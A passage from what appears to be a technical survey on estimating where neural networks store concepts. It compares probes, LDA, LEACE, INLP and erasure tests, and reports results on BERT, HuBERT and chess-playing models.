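Hernandez and Andreas (2021), in *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, turned the idea into a general measurement. They looked for the smallest d that satisfies

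accuracy from h − accuracy from Uᵀh ≤ α

on held-out data, with a tolerance α of 0.05. Rank is not differentiable, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. They therefore trained a new probe for every d from 1 to 32, and then for 64, 128 and so on up to the full width. The reader was a small neural network, because they wanted to know whether a subspace holds the information in any form.

The subspaces were small. Predicting which of 45 parts of speech a word has took between 4 and 10 dimensions in the tested layers of BERT. At layer 8, for example, 7 dimensions gave an accuracy of 88%. In a control task where each word has an arbitrary tag, reaching 75% at the same layer took 256 dimensions. The procedure therefore doesn't find a low rank for just any set of 45 labels.

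Seven dimensions is far fewer than the 44 that a centred linear probe with 45 labels could use. The non-linear reader may explain some of the gap, since it can draw curved boundaries between labels crowded into a small space. When Hernandez and Andreas replaced it with a linear reader, accuracy was generally slightly lower. The measured rank depends on both the subspace and the reader. The colour of an Othello disc is an extreme case, because a non-linear reader can extract it from the plane of ownership and turn, but no linear reader can, whatever the rank.

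If the reader is linear, the limited probe is an ordinary probe whose weight matrix has rank at most d. Training under this limit finds the directions that best predict the labels when only d are allowed. Training a full probe and then deleting its small singular values instead keeps the directions along which the weights are largest, which may not be the best ones for predicting the labels.

Only the subspace is meaningful, not the individual columns of U, as in the regions that Shafran and colleagues fitted. The columns also don't correspond to single neurons. When Hernandez and Andreas restricted the probe to a subset of BERT's 768 coordinates, it needed more than half of them to stay within the tolerance, although their greedy search may have missed smaller subsets.

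They also searched for subspaces inside subspaces. In many layers, the part-of-speech subspace contained another of roughly half the rank that was enough to distinguish types of noun or types of verb. Some layers had no such hierarchy. Some chess labels are nested in a similar way (occupied, white, white knight), and the same search could show whether their subspaces are nested too.

### Class means, covariance and discriminant analysis

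Three other estimators work from averages and covariances, and so need no training by gradient descent.

Principal component analysis of the class means uses a matrix Y with one column, μⱼ − μ, for each label j, where μⱼ is the mean activation for that label and μ is the overall mean. This assumes that a concept shifts the mean activation, so the method ignores differences in how the classes spread around their means. Subtracting μ plays the same role as centring a probe. Naowarat and colleagues decompose the matrix of class means without subtracting μ, which can add the direction of μ to the subspace.

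The covariance method uses a matrix C with one column per label, containing the covariance between each entry of the activation and an indicator zⱼ that is 1 for label j and 0 otherwise. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, show that

Cov(h, zⱼ) = qⱼ(μⱼ − μ)

where qⱼ is the proportion of examples with label j. The columns of C are therefore the centred class means, rescaled by how common each label is. With all dimensions included, the two methods give the same subspace. They differ when a researcher keeps only the largest singular values, because covariance gives rare labels less weight. Under a tight limit, the directions for queens would be among the first to go.

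Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) also takes into account how activations vary within each class. It looks for directions u that maximise

(uᵀΣ_b u) / (uᵀΣ_w u)

where Σ_b is the covariance between the class means and Σ_w is the covariance within classes. The solutions are the eigenvectors of Σ_w⁻¹Σ_b with non-zero eigenvalues, of which there are at most k − 1 for k labels. For two labels the formula reduces to the single direction Σ_w⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋). LDA rests on the assumption that every class has a normal distribution with the same covariance matrix.

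A small data set from Belrose and colleagues shows how far apart these directions can be. Let x₁ and the label z each be +1 or −1, independently of each other, and let x₂ = x₁ + z. There are four equally common activations:

| Activation (x₁, x₂) | Label z | x₂ − x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | +1 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −1 |

The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the means and the covariance both point along (0, 1). The best direction for a classifier is (−1, 1), because x₂ − x₁ always equals z. A probe learns to weight x₁, even though x₁ contains no information about the label by itself, because subtracting it cancels the variation in x₂ that is unrelated to z. LDA also finds (−1, 1) if we add a little noise to make Σ_w invertible.

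Either direction gives a one-dimensional subspace for z, but each does well on a different test. The table shows how many of the four points a linear classifier can label correctly using only each subspace, and how many it can still label correctly after an orthogonal projection removes that subspace (guessing gets two).

| Direction | Estimators | Correct from inside | Correct after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
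| (−1, 1) | Probe weights, LDA | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| (0, 1) | Class means, covariance | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The probe's direction is the best one for measuring the label, while the difference between the class means is the direction in which the activation changes with the label. The two coincide only under special conditions, such as when the variation within classes is uncorrelated and equal in all directions. A researcher who refers to "the" direction of a concept therefore has to specify which one they mean. For a chess square, this choice involves 12 dimensions, and the entries of the activations are almost certainly correlated because the positions of the pieces on a board are correlated.

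### LEACE

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, combines the two directions. Belrose and colleagues designed it to remove everything a linear classifier can use while changing the activations as little as possible.

*From Single Directions to Subspaces* first proves that the best linear predictor is no better than a constant guess exactly when all the class means are equal. This holds for any convex loss, including the usual softmax loss. The easier half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. Because the loss is convex, a linear predictor's average loss on the activations of one class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all classes have the same mean, the predictor therefore does no better than a constant guess equal to its output at that mean.

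Equal class means are equivalent to C = 0. A linear map A turns the covariance C into AC, so A erases all linear information about the labels if and only if AC = 0. Many maps satisfy this condition, including the orthogonal projection that removes the span of C. LEACE is the one that minimises the mean squared change:

r(h) = h − T⁻¹QT(h − μ)

The formula has four steps:

1. Subtract the overall mean μ and multiply by T = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is called whitening, and it gives the data a variance of 1 in every direction with no correlations.
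2. Apply Q, the orthogonal projection onto the span of TC, to pick out the part of the whitened activation that is correlated with the labels.
3. Multiply by T⁻¹ to return to the original coordinates.
4. Subtract the result from h.

If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.

In the four-point example, whitening moves the points to the corners of a square, at about (0.45, 1.34), (1.34, −0.45), (−1.34, 0.45) and (−0.45, −1.34). The two classes now occupy opposite sides of the square, so the difference between their means and the best direction for a classifier are the same. Working back to the original coordinates gives

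r(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂) − (0, x₂ − x₁) = (x₁, x₁)

LEACE measures the label along (−1, 1) and subtracts that amount along (0, 1). The result contains no information about z, and the mean squared change is 1. An orthogonal projection that removes the direction (0, 1) gives (x₁, 0), which also erases the label but has a mean squared change of 2. LEACE makes a smaller change because it keeps the part of x₂ that can be predicted from x₁.

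The map is an oblique projection, meaning that the part it removes is generally not at right angles to the part it leaves. This affects what counts as the LEACE subspace. The removed part, T⁻¹QT(h − μ), always lies in the span of C, which is the covariance method's subspace. Its position there depends on the activation's scores along the directions Σ⁻¹C, which span the LDA subspace. In the four-point example, a classifier gets all four points right from the removed part and only two from the remainder, matching the better figure in each column of the table. Naowarat and colleagues found a similar result on real activations, where LEACE was within one percentage point of LDA on retention and of the covariance method on leakage.

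*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes a related method, SPLINCE, which erases one label while preserving the activations' covariance with another.

The guarantee applies only to the data used to compute C and Σ, since a new sample will have slightly different means. It also covers only convex losses, which exclude accuracy. Suppose the "yes" examples have scores of −1, −1 and 2, and the "no" examples have scores of 1, 1 and −2. Both classes average zero, yet the rule "negative means yes" labels four of the six correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that AUROC can also differ from chance when the means are equal.

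An oblique projection can also lengthen an activation, as in the example, where (1, 0) becomes (1, 1). When Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE at every layer of some language models, the activations at certain layers grew without limit. They fixed this by mixing the LEACE map with the orthogonal projection, which also erases the label but never lengthens an activation.

If the correct label is known for every activation, as it is for board games, an even smaller edit subtracts the mean of the activation's class and adds the overall mean. Belrose and colleagues prove that this is the smallest change that removes all covariance with the labels. Because the edit requires the label in advance, it is better suited to constructing test data than to estimating a concept subspace.

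### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed an erasure method based on ordinary classifiers, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the label.
2. Project the activations onto the classifier's nullspace, the set of vectors to which all its rows give a score of zero.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected activations, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common label.

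In INLP, the concept subspace is the span of all the classifiers' rows. Each new classifier is at right angles to the earlier ones, so with a binary label every round removes one dimension. The method requires no assumption about how the activations are distributed, but its result depends on the classifier and the loss function.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds to remove the distinction between words with male and female associations from GloVe, a set of fixed word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. They concluded that the gender subspace spans "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions.

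The number of rounds doesn't support that conclusion, as the four-point example shows. The first classifier uses (−1, 1), and projecting that direction out leaves each point's position along (1, 1). In the order of the table, the values of x₁ + x₂ are 3, 1, −1 and −3, with labels +, −, + and −. A new classifier with a threshold of 2 gets three of the four right, so INLP runs another round. That round removes (1, 1), which leaves nothing of the activation. INLP has removed two dimensions to erase the label, when removing (0, 1) alone would have been enough, and it has also erased x₁, which was unrelated to the label.

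The same thing happens in wider spaces. Let δ be the difference between the two class means. Removing a classifier's direction at an angle θ to δ leaves a difference of length

|δ| sin θ

which is zero only if the classifier is exactly aligned with δ. If every classifier made an angle of 60° with the remaining difference, each round would leave 87% of it, and after ten rounds 24% would still be there. Classifiers have no reason to line up with δ when activations are correlated, because they also use their weights to cancel unrelated variation.

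Experimental results match the arithmetic. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) repeated the gender experiments with a single projection along the difference between class means. Linear classifiers did about as badly afterwards as they did after 35 rounds of INLP, and the remaining structure of the space changed less. INLP scored better on WEAT, a test for biased word associations, so the extra rounds removed something, though not necessarily gender information that a linear classifier could use. Belrose and colleagues compared INLP with LEACE on 18 parts of speech in BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left a classifier better than guessing the most common label.

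LEACE can remove at most one dimension fewer than the number of labels. Its figures of one dimension for gender and 17 for parts of speech equal that limit, so they don't show how many dimensions those concepts have either. In the earlier example of a label stored differently in two topics, LEACE would remove one dimension, although erasing the label completely takes two. The size of an erased subspace is the number of dimensions a particular method needed to remove to meet a particular standard of erasure. Classifiers that miss the difference between the means inflate INLP's figure, and the researcher's choice of labels limits LEACE's.

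*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) groups LEACE and SPLINCE as covariance-based methods, and INLP and RLACE as prediction-based methods. RLACE fixes the rank in advance and optimizes a projection against a classifier trained to recover the label. This avoids accumulating rounds, but the researcher still has to choose the rank.

### Partitioning the space without labels

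All these methods start from labels chosen by a researcher. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divide the whole activation space into orthogonal subspaces without labels. They assume that features come in independent groups, with at most one feature active in each group at a time. If a subspace contains exactly one group, activations projected onto it lie close to a few lines, and most have a near neighbour. If it mixes two groups, the projected points are more scattered.

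The method trains a rotation of the space to minimise the distance between each projected activation and its nearest neighbour. It starts with many small subspaces of equal size and merges two of them whenever their mutual information stays above a threshold, so the procedure determines the dimension of each subspace. In an artificial test with two groups of 20 features in a 12-dimensional space, it recovered both groups almost perfectly.

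The contents of one chess square fit half of the assumption, since a square holds at most one piece. The other half is doubtful because the 64 groups are far from independent. For example, a white king on e1 rules out a white king on every other square. A researcher would also have to work out afterwards what each subspace represents. Other methods do use labels or a hypothesis, but they fit the subspace by its effect on the network's output, so they belong with the evidence from interventions.

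### Choosing the dimension

Singular values give a quick first estimate of a subspace's dimension. If a centred matrix for 13 labels has five large singular values and seven tiny ones, its columns lie close to a five-dimensional subspace. With real data, the small values are almost never exactly zero. For example, three class means that lie on one line will span a plane when estimated from a finite sample. Repeating the estimate with shuffled labels shows how large the singular values would be from noise alone. The size of a singular value also depends on things other than importance, such as the scale of a coordinate when the matrix contains probe weights, or the frequency of a label when it is a covariance matrix.

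Held-out accuracy is a more direct guide to choosing the rank. A researcher can plot accuracy against rank and find where the curve flattens, or follow Hernandez and Andreas and take the smallest rank whose accuracy is within a stated tolerance. Held-out data are essential because a larger subspace makes it easier for the probe to overfit, which can even reduce accuracy slightly as the rank increases.

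The choice is harder when the curve has no clear bend. Naowarat and colleagues estimated a subspace for speaker identity in HuBERT, a speech model of width 768, from recordings of 1,172 people, and tested it on different speakers. The last column gives the error rate of a classifier that recognises speech sounds using only the speaker subspace, so a high value means the subspace contains little besides speaker identity.

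| Dimensions | Speaker accuracy inside | Speaker accuracy after removal | Speech-sound error inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 60.9% | 39.7% | 89.0% |
| 200 | 73.8% | 15.4% | 73.5% |
| 300 | 75.6% | 11.3% | 60.5% |
| 500 | 77.4% | 6.9% | 30.2% |
| 700 | 79.0% | 3.7% | 13.9% |

The full space gives 80.0%. Among the subspace sizes in the table, the rule selects 300 dimensions with a tolerance of five percentage points and 500 with a tolerance of three. The larger subspaces contain more information about the speaker, but also much more about what the speaker is saying. At 768 dimensions, the "speaker subspace" would be the whole space, so containment would be perfect but the term would be meaningless. A rank is therefore informative only when reported with its tolerance and some measure of what else the subspace contains.

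The tolerance has to be much stricter for chess. If a full probe is 99% accurate per square, a tolerance of 0.05 would allow accuracy to fall to 94%. At that level, if errors are independent, the chance of getting all 64 squares right is only about 2%. Average accuracy also depends very little on rare pieces. The two queens at the start of a game occupy 3% of the board, so a probe restricted to the subspace could misclassify both and still pass. A fairer rule would apply the tolerance to each of the 13 labels separately and choose the lowest rank at which every label meets it.

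## Evidence from decoding and erasure

An estimator returns a subspace even when the network doesn't represent the concept, so Naowarat and colleagues test the subspace with four measures. They split each activation h into the part inside the subspace, Ph, and the remainder, (I − P)h, and train new linear classifiers on each part. Some classifiers predict the concept the subspace should represent, and others predict a second concept it should leave out. In chess, the two concepts could be the contents of f3 and the contents of g5.

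| Measure | Definition | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | Accuracy for the concept inside the subspace | Accuracy on the full activation | Accuracy of always guessing the most common label |
| Leakage | Accuracy for the concept in the remainder | Accuracy of guessing | Accuracy on the full activation |
| Purity | Error rate for the second concept inside the subspace | Error rate of guessing | Error rate on the full activation |
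| Interference | Error rate for the second concept in the remainder | Error rate on the full activation | Error rate of guessing |

High retention with low leakage means the subspace contains the concept, and high purity with low interference means the subspace is separate from the second concept. The limits hold because a linear projection can't add anything that a linear classifier could use. In practice, a classifier with fewer inputs overfits less, so retention sometimes slightly exceeds its "best case".

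A subspace can score perfectly on some of these measures and still be useless. The whole activation space, for example, scores perfectly on retention and leakage. Naowarat and colleagues also warn that when a concept is hard to decode from the full activation, the other scores can look good because there was little to find. Raw percentages should also be read against their limits, since 58% accuracy is poor for two labels but would be impressive for 40.

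### Separate data for the subspace, the classifier and the test

The recommendation to use three separate data sets matters most for leakage. LEACE makes the class means exactly equal on the data used to fit it. A linear classifier trained on those same activations after erasure therefore has no linear signal to learn from, and its best option is a constant guess. It then scores at the guessing rate on any test set, even if the test activations still contain plenty of information about the concept. Earlier work on erasure, including the original tests of LEACE, often used the same data to fit the erasure and train the classifier.

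The difference can be large. Naowarat and colleagues used LEACE to remove speaker identity from the speech model HuBERT. When they fitted LEACE on one group of 40 speakers and trained the classifier on another 40, leakage was 54.4%. When they fitted it on the classifier's own training data, leakage was 2.7%, the same as guessing. This comparison changes two things, because the second version also uses the same speakers throughout.

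*Erasing the Wrong Thing* reports a milder case, in which the labels stay the same and only the people in the data change. It used LEACE to erase attributes such as smiling from the activations of four vision models. Afterwards, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and 0.538 to 0.554 on photographs of other people. The remaining signal comes from errors in the estimated means. Its squared size after whitening is proportional to the width of the activations and inversely proportional to the number of examples. A rare label, such as a black queen on a1, may have few relevant examples even in a large collection of games.

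### Gender and profession in BERT

Naowarat and colleagues first compared estimators on short biographies, each of which BERT turns into a single vector. Each biography is labeled with one of 2 genders and one of 28 professions. When gender is the first concept, profession is the second, and vice versa. All figures are percentages.

| Subspace | Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
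|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Probe weights | 99.3 | 98.7 | 70.0 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Covariance | 99.1 | 58.6 | 70.0 | 26.5 |
| Gender | Random | 60.3 | 99.1 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender | *Best case* | 99.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 25.3 |
| Profession | Probe weights | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Profession | Covariance | 72.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 | 15.2 |
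| Profession | Random | 53.4 | 74.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Profession | *Best case* | 74.7 | 30.0 | 46.5 | 0.9 |

The probe's weights and LEACE both give subspaces from which a classifier can read gender almost perfectly, so retention alone does not distinguish them. But a new classifier still gets 98.7% right after the probe's subspace is removed, compared with 58.6% after LEACE's is removed, which is about five points better than guessing.

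The 98.7% result also shows that a high-retention subspace need not be unique. The remainder is orthogonal to the probe's subspace, so gender can be read from at least two subspaces that share no direction. Naowarat and colleagues call this redundancy, but the network need not store separate copies. A single signal spread across many correlated coordinates would produce the same result. LEACE's success can't distinguish between these explanations, because removing one dimension always equalises the class means for a binary label.

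LEACE's oblique projection matches LDA on retention and the covariance method on leakage. No single orthogonal subspace in the comparison achieves both, so LEACE's scores need careful interpretation. This matters little for gender, because the covariance subspace alone does almost as well. For profession, the covariance subspace retains four points less than LEACE, and a classifier can read gender from that subspace with 99.2% accuracy.

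Naowarat and colleagues conclude that a geometric pattern found in one high-retention subspace may be absent from another. This applies to board games, where researchers usually look for structure among the weights of linear probes. They should check leakage before treating a subspace found this way as the place where the network stores the board.

There is a theoretical reason to expect several answers. Suppose the network writes a feature along a vector r, and a probe reads it with a vector p, scaled so that p·r = 1. The cosine between the two is then

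1 / (|p||r|)

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that a feature's representation direction r and its probe direction p can be almost perfectly orthogonal. For example, if r has length 1 and p has length 10, the angle between them is about 84°. The paper also proves that the two directions must nearly coincide if both vectors have lengths close to 1, but ordinary probe training does not require p to have a length close to 1.

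Probes for the same label can have different directions. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) trained linear probes five times, on different splits of the data, to read properties of mazes from a puzzle-solving network. Several probes reached accuracies between 77.8% and 84.9%, but their directions were unstable across runs.

### Correlated concepts

Purity and interference are not symmetrical. The gender subspace is too small to hold much information about 28 professions, and removing it barely affects how well they can be decoded. But removing the profession subspace with LEACE raises the error rate for gender from 0.9% to 15.1%.

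Part of this overlap comes from the data. Some professions in the biographies have many more women than others, so the class means for professions also differ in gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* gives a formula for the simplest case, with two binary labels z and w:

Cov(h, z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the proportion of examples with w = 1. Within the groups w = 0 and w = 1, respectively, c₀ and c₁ are the covariances between the activation and z, ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the proportions with z = 1, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the mean activations. The last term lies along μ₁ − μ₀ and is zero only if z and w are uncorrelated or μ₀ = μ₁.

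Castling kingside puts the white king on g1 and the white rook on f1 in one move, so the labels for these two facts correlate strongly. The covariance direction for the king will therefore include some of the direction for the rook, even if the network stores the two facts separately. Low purity for a pair of squares may come from the games in the sample, which a researcher can check by testing on positions where the correlation is weaker.

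Correlation also limits erasure. If z and w correlate, and the erased activations still differ in mean between the two values of w, then some linear information about z must remain among examples with the same w. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* tested this on chest X-rays, where w was a collapsed lung and z was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for it. Erasing the tube with LEACE reduced a linear probe's AUROC for the collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, but a linear classifier given the diagnosis could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.606. Some of this remaining signal was sampling error, but a smaller signal persisted when LEACE was fitted on the test activations themselves.

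With a variant that removes only the differences in z within each diagnosis, the probe's score for the collapsed lung stayed at 0.865. For chess, this suggests measuring leakage separately in positions with the correlated piece and positions without it, because both groups could still contain information even if the overall score is close to guessing.

### Phonemes and speakers in HuBERT

The second comparison used layer 11 of HuBERT, which produces a 768-number activation for each short stretch of speech. The concepts were the phoneme (39 classes of speech sound) and the speaker. Naowarat and colleagues estimated the subspaces from five hours of speech by 40 people. They trained the classifiers on 240 minutes from a second group of 40 people and tested them on another 100 minutes from the same group. Both groups had the same phoneme labels, but none of the speakers used to estimate the subspaces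 appeared in the evaluation.

| Subspace | Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoneme | Probe weights | 87.0 | 85.6 | 93.1 | 22.6 |
| Phoneme | LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 94.3 | 21.2 |
| Phoneme | Covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 94.8 | 21.1 |
| Phoneme | Random | 57.9 | 87.6 | 92.5 | 22.5 |
| Phoneme | *Best case* | 87.8 | 7.8 | 97.3 | 20.1 |
| Speaker | Probe weights | 47.3 | 63.0 | 73.8 | 12.4 |
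| Speaker | LEACE | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| Speaker | Covariance | 18.0 | 54.4 | 39.4 | 12.5 |
| Speaker | Random | 7.5 | 77.4 | 42.3 | 12.4 |
| Speaker | *Best case* | 79.9 | 2.7 | 92.2 | 12.2 |

When accuracy is rescaled so that guessing is 0% and the full activation is 100%, LEACE's phoneme subspace retains 94% and leaks 27%. Its speaker subspace retains 60% and leaks 67%, so more information about the speaker lies outside the subspace than inside it. Naowarat and colleagues describe the phoneme subspace as well contained, which is fair in comparison with the speaker subspace. But 27% is still a substantial leak, and it appeared on labels used to fit LEACE.

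Although the best speaker and phoneme subspaces contain their concepts poorly, they hardly overlap. Removing either one leaves the error rate for the other concept within about one percentage point of its best value. Good separation between two estimated subspaces therefore doesn't prove that either contains its whole concept.

Forty people may be too few to reveal the directions that distinguish people in general. With 1,172 speakers and the dimension still at 40, LEACE's retention rose by 12 percentage points and its leakage fell by about 15. Adding dimensions, up to 700, improved containment further but steadily reduced purity (see the earlier table of subspace sizes). With the speaker subspace removed, the phoneme error rate was only 17.1% at 500 dimensions, compared with 12.2% on the full activation, so HuBERT's phoneme information survives the loss of almost two thirds of the space.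 At 700 dimensions, the error rate rose to 36.6%. Other layers didn't solve the problem either. Early layers gave higher speaker retention but also much higher leakage.

Like phonemes, the contents of a chess square come from a fixed set. Every game uses the same 13 labels, so a researcher can show the estimator all of them in advance. This is not possible for speaker identity, because new speakers can always appear, and a subspace for the individual style of chess players would have the same problem.

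### Fewer dimensions than labels

Some concepts fit into far fewer dimensions than they have labels. Besides parts of speech, Hernandez and Andreas studied the grammatical relation between two connected words, such as subject or object, which has 45 labels. Their rank-limited probes needed only three to six dimensions for each word to come within five percentage points of full accuracy. In layer 1 of ELMo, three dimensions gave 93%. A linear classifier also limited to three dimensions reached 91%, compared with 96% on the full activations, so curved decision boundaries explain only a small part of the compression.

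As with parts of speech, the low rank was specific to the real labels. When each pair of words had an arbitrary relation, the probe at the same layer reached only 40% accuracy and needed 512 dimensions. Another comparison task was less useful because probes could learn it from 7 to 23 dimensions, about as many as the corresponding real task needed. It had only three possible answers, which Hernandez and Andreas suspect the probe could easily memorise. A comparison task with 13 labels, as in chess, would fall between these two cases.

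These experiments showed that a small subspace can be enough to decode parts of speech or grammatical relations. They measured how much of this information the subspace retained but not how much remained outside it, so they don't establish that the network confines the information to those dimensions. Later results on gender in BERT show that much of the information about a property can remain outside a subspace that is sufficient to decode it.

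### Controls for a decoding claim

Retention should be reported alongside the retention of random subspaces of the same dimension, which can be surprisingly high. Naowarat and colleagues repeated the biography experiment on a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions. Retention of profession was 84.1% for a random 28-dimensional subspace, the same as for the full activation, so LEACE's 84.4% is not evidence that its subspace is special. The two subspaces differ in leakage, which was 38.0% for LEACE and 84.2% for the random subspace.

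*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) derives how much of a difference between two activations a random subspace preserves. If P projects onto a random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, then for any fixed vector δ

E[|Pδ|²] = (k/d)|δ|²

With 28 dimensions out of 768, the projection keeps 3.6% of the squared length, or about 19% of the length. Variation within each class shrinks too, so the classes may still be easy to tell apart. This explains why a concept that dominates the activations can be readable from almost any subspace of moderate size.

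A subspace estimated from shuffled labels is a stricter baseline. The class means differ only by chance, and these differences are largest along the directions in which activations vary most. The resulting subspace is random, but it tends to include the high-variance directions that an estimate from the real labels might also include by accident.

A different control concerns the classifier's ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed in every sentence. A probe can solve this control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their tags. The difference between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task is the probe's selectivity. On layer 1 of ELMo they found:

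| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network is only a tenth of a percentage point more accurate on the real task, but it has much more capacity to memorise. Limiting a probe's rank reduces that capacity, which is a reason to use subspace probes regardless of geometry. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes identified parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher in the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may arise because it makes the word itself easier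 to identify.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks look nothing like language. In real sentences "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the ideal solution is just to memorise each word's tag. The objection is sound if selectivity is meant to measure how well a network represents grammar, but it is weaker if control tasks are used only to check whether a probe could have succeeded by memorising.

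The best control for chess would target a shortcut that a chess probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers an example. Its probes predict which hidden states, copied from a chain of reasoning, help a language model answer correctly. States from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. One control therefore gives all states at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

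In chess, the move number is a similar shortcut. The white king is usually on e1 at move 3 and elsewhere by move 30. Shuffling the contents of a square among positions with the same move number would show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the stage of the game.

Probing an untrained network with the same architecture tests whether the information comes from training. Random weights preserve much of the input, and a word's identity often determines its part of speech. Hernandez and Andreas could predict parts of speech from an untrained BERT with 72% accuracy using 14 dimensions. From layer 1 of the trained network, they reached 84% using five. For this task, training improved accuracy and made the encoding more compact, so comparisons with an untrained network should report both accuracy and the number of dimensions.

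Testing on data from a different distribution can show that a subspace depends on quirks of the sample used to estimate it, as testing on new speakers did for HuBERT. A subspace estimated from human chess games could be tested on games of random legal moves, where castled kings, standard openings and typical pawn structures are much rarer. If retention drops sharply, the subspace may depend on features of human games, or the network may be failing on unfamiliar positions. Comparing the subspace with the full activation on the same games distinguishes these explanations.

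Finally, leakage depends on the type of classifier. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that is present from information that a linear probe can decode. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, linear classifiers were close to chance on new photographs of faces after LEACE, but small neural networks reached AUROCs of 0.863 to 0.903. Low linear leakage would therefore not prove that a chess model had lost the position of a piece. Similarly, a linear test would show low leakage for the colour of an Othello disc, even though the activation fully determines it, because no linear classifier can extract colour from ownership and turn.

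### Decoding without use

A subspace could pass every test above and still have no effect on the network's output. A network may compute a fact and then not use it, or retain it because it correlates with something useful. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites experiments by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately recovered concepts that the task didn't require.

The layer where a probe is most accurate may not be one where the tokens it reads influence the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a linear probe could read the count accurately from the tokens for image patches with objects, but those tokens no longer influenced the answer. Tokens for the same kind of patch did influence the answer in the middle layers, where probes could read the count from them only weakly.

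Decoding after erasure doesn't directly show what the rest of the network can recover, because each measurement trains a new classifier after the edit, while the network's later layers have fixed weights and can't adapt in the same way. Belrose and colleagues saw the effect of refitting when they erased gender from the biographies. Erasure reduced the difference in how well a classifier recognised men's and women's professions from 0.198 to 0.084, but refitting the classifier on the erased activations raised it to 0.158. Leakage can therefore overstate what the later layers can recover. It can also understate it, because those layers are non-linear and the classifiers are usually linear.

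The direction of a probe is also a poor guide to which features affect a model's output. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and by how much they affected the model's output. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%, with a rank correlation of 0.10. Adding information about how often and how strongly each feature was active identified more of the influential ones. Tiwari and colleagues still had to change the activations and observe what the model did to separate the features that drive the output from those that only change the probe's score.

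## Evidence from interventions

Decoding tests train a new classifier to read a subspace, whereas interventions use the network's own later layers. A researcher changes the activation partway through the computation, runs the remaining layers as usual, and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

The most specific test of this kind is a subspace swap. It needs two inputs, a base input with activation h and a source input with activation h₂. The researcher replaces the part of h inside the subspace with the same part of h₂,

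h' = h − UUᵀh + UUᵀh₂

and continues the base run from h'. Everything at right angles to the subspace stays the same. In chess, the base game might have a white knight on f3 and the source game an empty f3. If the subspace holds the contents of f3 and nothing else, the network should stop proposing moves by that knight and otherwise carry on as before. Erasing the subspace gives a vaguer test, because a board with no information about f3 has no correct set of legal moves to compare with the output.

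A tiny network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows how much depends on the choice of direction. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden units,

h = x₁(0.94, 0.34) + x₂(−0.34, 0.94)

and answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. Take (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source. If the network stores x₁ separately, swapping x₁ alone should change the answer from false to true.

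- Swapping the first hidden unit gives (0.60, 0.94) and a score of −0.26, which is still false.
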